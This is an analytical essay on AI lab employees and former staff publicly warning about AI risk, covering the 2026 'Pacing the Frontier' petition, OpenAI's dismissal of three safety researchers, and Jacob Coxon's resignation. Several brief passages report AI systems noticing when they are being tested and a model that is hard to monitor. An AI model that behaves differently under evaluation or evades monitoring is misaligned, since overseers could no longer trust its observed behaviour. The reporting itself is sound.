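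The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. That was their only request, and they did not ask any company to change its plans.

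### A petition that employers supported

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement almost immediately. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her employer.

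In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a count of the letter's signatures from the first evening, using LinkedIn for company sizes. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The order matches how strongly each company backed the letter. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed it, OpenAI issued a supportive statement, and Google had posted nothing from its official account by the next morning. Employees may speak more readily when their managers agree with them. But Anthropic probably also employs more people who worry about AI risk, which would produce the same order.

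Meta is a better test because its chief executive disagreed with the petition. Mark Zuckerberg argued on the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the more dangerous course, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the petition. Meta AI's chief scientist and the company's director of alignment and risk had both signed. Senior staff can evidently differ from their chief executive on what governments should do, although these two may not have known what he was about to publish.

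In 2024, the four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter all stayed anonymous. Two years later, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. The increase may not mean that employees had become much freer to criticise the lab, because the 2024 signatories wanted labs to give up some of their power over their own staff, while those of 2026 wanted a government to build something the labs had also asked for.

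The statement's wording also made it easy to sign. It opens with the hope of "a dramatically better future" and never mentions extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, called it "softpedaling". He said that bridge engineers who thought their bridge might collapse would look bad if they began by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agreed that the text was ambiguous but thought it should be, because people with very different views of the danger could then all sign it.

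### Criticism closer to the employer

Evan Hubinger went further when he backed Jacob Coxon in September 2026. He estimated the odds of human extinction and also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found such replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation.

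Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He wrote that researchers' methods can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

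A legislator could use these statements, for example by asking Anthropic when it expects to have a plan. But neither researcher accused the company of breaking a promise or asked it to cancel a project. Their posts were also consistent with Anthropic's position, since the company had called in June for a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Several colleagues then posted similar warnings, which are collected in the LessWrong post *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for self-improving AI, wrote that the public could not rely on voluntary slowdowns and that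 labs urgently needed shared safety standards.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "vie" wrote that there had been "no shortage of this attitude" at the company all along, but that its communications had not shown it. Before Pachocki's essay appeared, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, had already admitted to holding back. If they are right, the main change was that staff felt able to say more of what they already believed.

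Pachocki also revealed more than his juniors did. He wrote that internal results led him to expect AI systems to increasingly drive their own development. As chief scientist, he has the authority to make that public, but an engineer who published the same results without permission could be breaking her NDA.

Staff came closer to opposing their employers earlier in 2026, in a letter on military AI titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for resistance to Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military use of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The employees still directed their accusations at government officials. Google later signed a Pentagon deal without the limits they wanted.

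| Public statement | Whom it addressed | What it revealed | Did management agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government | How many staff were worried | Yes at OpenAI and Anthropic, no at Meta |
| Hubinger's and Marks's posts | The public, about Anthropic and its rivals | Their judgement that no adequate plan or method exists | Largely, on the danger and the need for a way to slow down |
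| OpenAI posts in September | The whole industry | Little beyond what the chief scientist had published | Yes |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | The government and, indirectly, their own companies | Opposition among staff | Only in part |

None of these statements is known to have revealed a fact that management wanted to keep secret. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, described this limit when he objected to the Right to Warn letter in 2024. He wrote that lab leaders had always tolerated and even supported public warnings about AI, but that sharing confidential information was the "one red line". He feared that if safety staff claimed a right to share such information, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings.

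The line is less clear for employees whose job is to share information with outsiders. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October got into trouble while doing that kind of work.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak worked on monitoring models' written reasoning and was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and was seeking an agreement between labs not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Jasmine Wang helped lead the programme that prepares OpenAI's written arguments that its systems are safe.

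The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each gave a separate account on social media.

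Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. He said the company's reason, given only orally, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three added that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it. Korbak had tried to follow the rules that existed at the time.

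Balesni says OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). He replied that he had coordinated his work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

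Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to act. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

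OpenAI responded on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not describe the violations or connect them to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Turner, Scorah and Koch, who support whistleblowers and sharply criticise OpenAI, wrote on 12 October that the company had offered no further evidence.

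### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three for how they handled information, at least officially. Wang acknowledges opening the email, and Balesni acknowledges sharing edited material with outsiders. The main disagreements are about four things:

- **The rules.** OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was still developing those for the investigation.
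- **Permission.** Korbak and Balesni say their jobs required the contacts. OpenAI has not said publicly which contact, document or recipient broke a rule.
- **The leak.** On 1 September, The Information published an article about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make it harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the article damaged their own work.
- **A board memo.** The researchers deny a rumour that they were involved in sharing a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

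Both accounts of the rules may be partly true, because a company can have a clear general policy on confidential documents and still leave its staff unsure how to apply it when they have to help an outside investigator. The three also worded their letter more carefully than an outright denial, writing that they do not "believe" they went beyond their jobs and that Korbak did his best. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for not publishing its findings, but this leaves outsiders with no way to check them.

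Public criticism alone is a weak explanation for Korbak's dismissal. He had been especially outspoken in early September about how hard Astra was to monitor, but so had Pachocki, who was not dismissed. The researchers could more plausibly argue that OpenAI objected to how much they were telling outsiders in private. That would still be a serious matter for public oversight, even if OpenAI is right that it punished nobody for speaking out.

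An employee can also break a real rule but be dismissed mainly for another reason. Checking for this requires knowing how OpenAI treated others who did the same thing. Suppose that 200 employees broke rules on sensitive information in a year, and that 20 of them were outspoken about safety. If the company dismissed three of the 200 at random, the chance that all three were outspoken would be about 1 in 1,150. But if the rule concerned contact with evaluators, perhaps only 30 people broke it, including the same 20, and the chance would be 28%. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so a high share of them among those dismissed is weak evidence of retaliation until OpenAI reveals who else broke the rule and how seriously.

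### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

Earlier, in spring 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*: Leopold Aschenbrenner, of its superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. Silicon UK noted that the decision followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

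Aschenbrenner gave his side on a podcast that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign spies, and that HR gave him a formal warning for sharing it with the board after a major security incident. He said the company later told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. He also said he lost his job shortly before nearly $1 million in equity would have vested.

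An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Like Balesni, he says he removed sensitive details, followed the company's customs and then learned that it had lost trust in him. The close resemblance between their accounts could mean that OpenAI uses its rules on sharing information against troublesome staff, or that safety researchers tend to overestimate how much they may share.

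Ryan Beiermeister, a senior OpenAI executive responsible for safety policy, opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 for reasons unrelated to leaks. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The order of events does not show that OpenAI dismissed her for objecting to the plan. The colleague's complaint and the findings of any investigation would be much better evidence, but they are not public.

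Beiermeister and Aschenbrenner had both objected internally to particular decisions or failures at OpenAI. If either is right about why they were fired, objecting privately was riskier than telling the public that AI might kill everyone. The number of employees who warn about AI on social media would then be a poor measure of how safe it is to oppose a product launch in a meeting.

### Did the dismissals frighten other employees?

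Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way OpenAI dismissed them was "chilling" its open culture. Wang thought the message to colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Even if the company acted fairly, dismissals like these can frighten employees, who know only that three colleagues lost their jobs and that nobody will tell them exactly why.

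In the days after the letter, the main evidence for this claim was the three researchers' own word. They probably heard from worried former colleagues, but they also had a reason to present the harm as affecting others too. Forlini reported on 9 October that the debate was continuing inside OpenAI, so the staff had not stopped talking entirely.

OpenAI employees kept speaking after the earlier dismissals. Four signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously within months of Aschenbrenner's departure. After Beiermeister left, hundreds signed *Pacing the Frontier* openly, with their employer's support. The anonymous signatures are the better sign of fear, because those employees were asking for something OpenAI had not already agreed to.

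Comparing the number of posts before and after 1 October would be a misleading way to look for a change. September was an unusual month, with a major model release, Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation, so staff would probably have posted less in October even if OpenAI had dismissed nobody. The numbers are also small. If safety staff had published 60 critical posts in September and 45 in October, the fall of 15 would be only about one and a half times the variation expected by chance (√(60 + 45) ≈ 10).

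Comparing OpenAI's staff with those of another lab would help to control for the effect of the news. Google DeepMind would be a better choice than Anthropic, which was about to list its shares, because companies usually restrict what their staff say before a listing. The comparison should also separate general warnings about AI from criticism of the employer's decisions. If the dismissals frightened people, criticism of the employer should fall more than general warnings, and more of it should come from anonymous sources.

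Korbak and Balesni say they got into trouble for talking privately to outside safety organisations. Colleagues who want to avoid the same trouble might keep posting about extinction but tell evaluators such as METR less, so even a careful count of public posts could miss the main effect. Evaluators would notice this before anyone else, and they could publish how many employees answered their questions directly, how long the answers took, and how often a manager or lawyer had to approve them first.

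## How often do people criticise a lab after leaving it?

At least seven of 16 safety and policy staff who left OpenAI between late 2023 and August 2024 have since publicly criticised the company by name. Two others said friendly farewells, and it is unclear what the remaining seven have said.

No one seems to have published a share like this for any frontier lab, so these figures come from combining two lists of departures and matching the names to later statements. In one of the closest published counts, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) found at least five notable resignations or group statements over safety at frontier labs since 2023. One was by Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The count leaves out people who left without making news, so it can't show how common such warnings are.

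*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* has the opposite gap. It lists the more than 500 former OpenAI staff, mentioned earlier, who might have signed exit agreements. The list was compiled to find out who was free to criticise the company, and it does not record who had criticised it.

### Sixteen people who left OpenAI

Goldman's August 2024 article names 11 safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, her main source. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* had discussed a similar list that May, with five people who are not on Goldman's. One is Cullen O'Keefe, whom Mowshowitz set aside because he worked on policy and law. Both lists are useful here because they include people for having left, whether or not they had spoken out.

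Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's group working on future AI had shrunk from about 30 people to 16, which implies about 14 departures. The combined list is slightly longer, probably because he defined the group differently. It therefore seems to include most of the people he had in mind.

In this count, a critic is someone who faulted OpenAI's conduct or leaders under their own name after leaving, alone or by signing a joint document. People whose strongest known statement was a general warning about AI would go in a separate class, but none of the 16 belongs there. People who were friendly at first and critical later count as critics.

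| Person | Left OpenAI | Strongest known statement | Time to first known criticism | Next work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Named criticism | 1 day | Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Named criticism | Under 3 weeks | AI Futures Project |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 (dismissed) | Named criticism | About 2 months | Founded an investment firm |
| William Saunders | February 2024 | Named criticism | Nearly 5 months | Not established |
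| Todor Markov | By August 2024 | Named criticism | Over 7 months | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | By August 2024 | Named criticism | Over 7 months | Not established |
| Ryan Lowe | By May 2024 | Named criticism | About 11 months or more | Not established |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Friendly farewell | None known | Founded an AI company |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Friendly farewell | None known | Anthropic |
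| Cullen O'Keefe | By May 2024 | Unclassified | None known | Institute for Law & AI |
| Pavel Izmailov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda | 2024 | Unclassified | None known | Not established |

The seven unclassified people may not have been silent. Press reports of their departures quote nothing from them, but a remark on a podcast or social media would be easy to miss. The lowest possible share of critics assumes that none of the seven criticised OpenAI, and the highest assumes that all of them did:

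lowest share = 7 ÷ 16 = 44%

highest share = (7 + 7) ÷ 16 = 88%

The true share is probably nearer the low end, because reporters tend to notice when a former OpenAI safety researcher criticises the company. Wu and Lowe count as critics only because they signed joint documents, and a stricter definition that excluded them would reduce the lowest share to 5 ÷ 16, or 31%. For Goldman's 11 names alone, the range is 36% to 82%.

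We can also count the critics as a share of the whole team, including the people who stayed. If all seven critics came from the original 30, about 23% of the team had left and criticised OpenAI by April 2025. This is close to the 20% in the invented example near the beginning, in which two of ten critics who joined a lab later resigned and spoke. But the two people in that example spoke freely for eight years, while Wu and Lowe are each known only to have signed one document.

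### What the critics said

Leike made the most specific early complaint. He wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, so reporters could check his complaint against that promise. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never gave the team what it had promised. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work to match each new model, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Mowshowitz thought their reply contained nothing new.

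Saunders took longer to criticise OpenAI. He had worked on the superalignment team with Leike and resigned on 15 February 2024. He announced this online, describing some of his work, but answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit. In June he signed the Right to Warn letter, which addressed AI companies in general. In a podcast interview in early July, he compared OpenAI to the Titanic and said it was putting shiny products first. In August, a few weeks before he testified to the US Senate, he and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They said OpenAI's complaints about the bill did "not seem in good faith".

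Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, so he is not among the 16, and he is hard to classify. He complained about OpenAI's limits on publishing, but Fortune found no overt attacks on the company in his long farewell essay, and Altman was among those who had commented on drafts. Brundage expected to be more persuasive outside OpenAI because people often dismiss industry warnings as hype. Adding him would make the lowest share 41% if his essay counts as a general warning and 47% if his complaint about publishing counts as criticism.

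On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to consider their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. The former employees' brief made much the same accusation (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Most of the twelve had worked on safety or policy. They included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wu, Markov, Steven Adler and Gretchen Krueger.

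Markov also submitted his own three-page declaration, in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. He inferred that Altman was probably also misleading staff about OpenAI's charter, in which the company had promised to put safety first and avoid a dangerous race. He called the charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic recruits. OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman, but said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders.

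Less than two weeks later, critics of OpenAI's restructuring took the matter to California's attorney general in a second letter. Fortune named nine former OpenAI employees among the signatories. Five of them had also signed the court brief: Adler, Krueger, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Girish Sastry. Lowe and three others had not. Much of the public criticism thus came from a small group who spoke repeatedly, so counting documents or news stories would overstate the number of critics.

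Adding the eight of the twelve who are not on the list of 16 would be a similar mistake, because they would be counted for having criticised OpenAI, while colleagues who left at the same time and said nothing would be left out. It would raise the lowest share to 15 ÷ 24, or 63%.

### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026, several departures drew attention to "loud quitting". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did not say which actions he meant, and CNN (2026) found only vague references to Anthropic in the letter. The letter was a general warning, though it hinted at criticism of his employer.

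Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was much more specific. Two days after Sharma resigned, she announced in the New York Times that she was leaving because ChatGPT would carry advertising. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig predicted, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, that the need for revenue would give the company strong incentives to break its own rules. Readers could judge her argument without confidential information because the plan and the promises were public.

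Tech Brew presented Sharma and Hitzig as part of a wave of protest, along with Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of xAI who left in the same week. The co-founders' farewells were friendly, although Musk, who ran the company, implied that he had pushed them out. Of the four, only Hitzig had named her employer and said what it was doing wrong.

More specific criticism did not always reach more people than a general warning. According to Lichtenberg, Leike's thread drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter drew about a million in its first 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's resignation post that September passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to Coxon posting after the American public had turned against data centres.

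Most public criticism by people leaving labs has been aimed at OpenAI, and Anthropic largely avoided it until Coxon resigned, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic may have given its staff less to complain about. People who leave Anthropic over safety may also have more to lose, because they may see no better lab to join, whereas staff who lose faith in OpenAI can move to a lab they consider safer. Anthropic's secret severance terms may also have kept some people quiet before mid-2024. Without the number of departures from each company, we can't tell whether Anthropic's former staff are less likely to criticise it or whether fewer safety staff have left.

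In the summer of 2026, several senior safety staff left OpenAI with far less publicity than Hitzig. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* names the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Axios quotes no parting statement from any of them. It reports that the teams responsible for the company's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation, but one source described the wider executive changes as an overdue removal of weak managers.

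It is too early to call these four silent. By early December they had been gone for only a few months, and three of the seven critics in the table (Markov, Wu and Lowe) took longer than five months to criticise OpenAI by name.

### Moves to rival labs

Four of the 16 are known to have stayed in AI development. Leike and Markov went to Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Schulman also went to Anthropic, but he left OpenAI on friendly terms and said he wanted to focus on making AI systems do what people intend. Sutskever founded a company. Of the three known to have gone elsewhere, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner criticised OpenAI and O'Keefe is unclassified. So two of the four who stayed in AI development were critics, as were at least two of the other three, but these groups are far too small to show whether moving to a rival makes people more or less outspoken.

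A researcher who moves to Anthropic may feel freer to criticise OpenAI but now has a reason to be gentler on Anthropic, so counting only their statements about OpenAI would overstate how much public scrutiny they add. Joining a rival also gives the old employer an easy reply. When OpenAI defended its restructuring against the twelve, it pointed out that Anthropic had the same corporate structure and that some of the twelve now worked there. This raised the question of why the critics accepted the structure at one company and opposed it at the other, but it didn't answer their complaint that OpenAI had broken its own promises.

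Leaving a lab for a nonprofit or government institute doesn't necessarily make people more outspoken. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share their criticisms of labs beyond a few trusted people. She blamed confidentiality, but also researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than advocates, and the labs' informal power. A lab could become less willing to collaborate on research, for example, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. Another commenter argued that people who lead AI policy or safety testing have an extra reason not to attack a company, because it could make them look partisan. O'Keefe has said that no non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI binds him, so if he has stayed quiet, such caution is a more likely reason than a contract.

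### Are resignation letters job applications?

Some people ridiculed Sharma's letter for having footnotes. Stanton, a journalist at PC Gamer, quoted a joke that the AI safety resignation letter was "now a distinct literary genre". A more serious suspicion is that people write these letters to impress their next employer.

If so, we would expect people to publish their criticism before they have a new job, and to aim it at employers who would approve. Leike fits this best. He posted his criticism the day after leaving, and within two weeks Fortune was describing his new team at Anthropic, where his role was almost identical to the one he had left. But he probably didn't need the publicity. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, points out that Leike had helped invent a technique that made chatbots useful, and that both he and Sutskever could have found prestigious, well-paid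 work on making AI more capable.

The other cases fit less well. Markov was already working at Anthropic when he attacked Altman, at least seven months after leaving OpenAI. He told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Sutskever, who was about to start a company and would need investors and staff, praised OpenAI's leaders. Sharma said he planned to study poetry and become "invisible". Saunders gave no reason when he resigned, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to advertise himself.

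Speaking out can still help a career outside the labs, because donors and reporters are more likely to notice a researcher whose resignation made headlines. Kokotajlo was well known by the time his forecasting group published its work, and Brundage wrote that he hoped to found or join a policy nonprofit. This gives people a motive to criticise a lab publicly when they leave, but their criticism can still be true. Fortune's reporting supported Leike's complaint about computing power, whatever his motive was.

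Salib treats the departures themselves as evidence. He argues that OpenAI was perhaps the best place in the world to work on AI safety, so people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had abandoned the effort. He concludes that either OpenAI had stopped taking the danger seriously or the people who left were deluded. This overlooks the simpler possibility that another lab offered a better place to do the same work. Leike's move to Anthropic suggests that he had lost faith in OpenAI, but we know this mainly because he explained why he left, and we can't infer the same about a colleague who gave no reason.

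### Did releasing former staff increase criticism?

OpenAI told former employees on 23 May 2024 that it would not enforce its non-disparagement terms. Two of the seven critics, Kokotajlo and Leike, had spoken before that date, and five spoke afterwards. The higher count afterwards does not necessarily mean that former employees became more likely to criticise OpenAI, because half of the 16 had not left by then.

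It is fairer to compare the eight people who had left by 23 May with the eight who left later. At least five of the earlier group (63%) and at least two of the later group (25%) became critics. If anything, the people who left while OpenAI still used the old agreement have been more outspoken than those who left after it dropped the clause. But five of the later group are unclassified, and if all five have criticised OpenAI, that group's share would be 88%. The earlier group also included more of the prominent people whose statements reporters sought out.

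The individual histories are more informative than the totals. Saunders declined to comment while the agreements were in force and criticised OpenAI by name about six weeks after it gave them up. Lowe spoke only warmly of Leike in May 2024 and signed the letter to the attorney general about 11 months later. Markov's declaration would have clearly breached the old terms, which put the kind of equity he held at risk. These cases are consistent with the contracts having kept people quiet, though none of the three is known to have cited the contracts as a reason.

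Other things changed at the same time. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, which gave its former members a new grievance. Vox's reports on the exit agreements also gave people a reason to distrust the company, as Markov's declaration shows. Leike and Kokotajlo had also shown that a former employee could speak out without obvious punishment. Later, SB 1047 and the plan to restructure the company each gave former staff something specific to oppose and an official to write to. Wu, Markov and Lowe appear as critics only because of the dispute over restructuring.

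Some of the critics had probably disagreed with OpenAI's leaders well before they resigned. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* examined a copy with 702 signatures and did not find Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders or Kokotajlo. At least four of the seven critics were therefore missing from that copy, compared with about 9% of all employees. The four may have signed a later version, and O'Keefe was missing too, so the letter is only a rough guide to dissent. But it suggests that releasing people from a contract mostly lets existing critics speak, and has less effect on people who were content when they left.

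### Who is missing from the count?

People who leave a lab quietly are harder to find than those who speak publicly about leaving. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, notes that outsiders often read even a quiet departure from an AI company as a signal. That is true of well-known researchers, but an engineer who tested chatbots for harmful answers and then moved to a bank would probably never appear on a list of safety departures.

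Such gaps can have a large effect. If the two lists included every critic but only half of the people who had not criticised OpenAI, there would be 18 non-critics instead of nine, and the lowest share would fall from 44% (7 of 16) to 28% (7 of 25). The match with Kokotajlo's estimate suggests that the lists missed few people in the small group working on future AI. The lists are much less likely to be complete for policy staff and for those who worked on the safety of existing products.

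OpenAI was also an unusual case in 2024. A boardroom crisis had just ended in the removal of directors concerned about safety, and the company had dissolved the team most of these people belonged to. The share could be much lower at Google DeepMind or Meta. Nobody has published a list like Goldman's for either company.

A better count would start with a group chosen before anyone left, such as everyone named on a lab's safety papers in a given year. It would then track what each person said one, two and three years after leaving, including those who went to other labs. To show how joining a lab affects critics, it would also need to record what each person said before being hired. Few of these 16 were known as public critics of AI companies before they joined OpenAI, so their later criticism was mostly new and can't show whether critics who join a lab are as outspoken after leaving as they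 were before.

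## Do former insiders make better public witnesses than people who never joined?

Former insiders are better witnesses about what happens inside a lab, but the best-known cases give little reason to trust them over well-informed outsiders on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he mostly gave a general warning that an outsider could have given, and only a small part of what he said drew on what he had seen.

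### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, then 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", and that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Nolan reports that he said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a later post in which Coxon suggested that the answer might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

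According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, and that private companies should not decide alone to build such systems. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would "have to cut corners". He could consistently call Anthropic irresponsible only if he thought racing was irresponsible however carefully the company did it, and people who have never worked at a lab can make that judgement too.

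Some reports gave Jacob Coxon more safety expertise than he had. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a "former safety researcher", but he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from an enormous amount of data. He was therefore better placed to judge how fast models were improving than how well their safeguards worked. The profile *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that a former colleague called him a "normal researcher". It also says he discovered *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the danger of rogue AI, as a schoolboy, so he knew the main argument years before he had any inside knowledge.

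### Which claims needed an insider?

| Coxon's claim | Could an outsider have made it? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Yes | Not in advance |
| Lab executives are more frightened in private than they sound in public | Only from hearsay | Partly, by asking other staff |
| Models know when someone is testing them | Yes, outside evaluators had reported it | Yes, with further tests |
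| Lab staff no longer check AI-written code carefully | Only from hearsay | Yes, from company records |

The first claim drew nearly all the attention, although it was the oldest. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Coxon added that people at the labs believed it too, and Evan Hubinger and other current staff confirmed this.

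Coxon made the claim about code a month later, in testimony to the New York City Council. Anthropic's chief executive had already said that AI wrote most of the company's code. Coxon added that "people do not check it that carefully anymore" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). He gave no figures, but his testimony suggests questions that an outsider might not have known to ask. A legislator could ask each lab what share of AI-written code a person reads before the lab uses it, and whether that share has fallen.

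### The response in Congress

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). View counts can include the same person several times, so the audience may have been smaller. By 13 September, paddo counted 169 million views of the first post alone.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he and a colleague would soon introduce a bill he had already been drafting, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

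The House's Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House had only four days in session left before the election. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon seems to have gained attention for ideas that politicians already had. By early December, Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI.

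Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo points out that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy, because Amodei's essay called for a slower pace but ruled out halting model training. An insider's warning can therefore persuade a chief executive without changing what the company is willing to do.

### Testimony in New York

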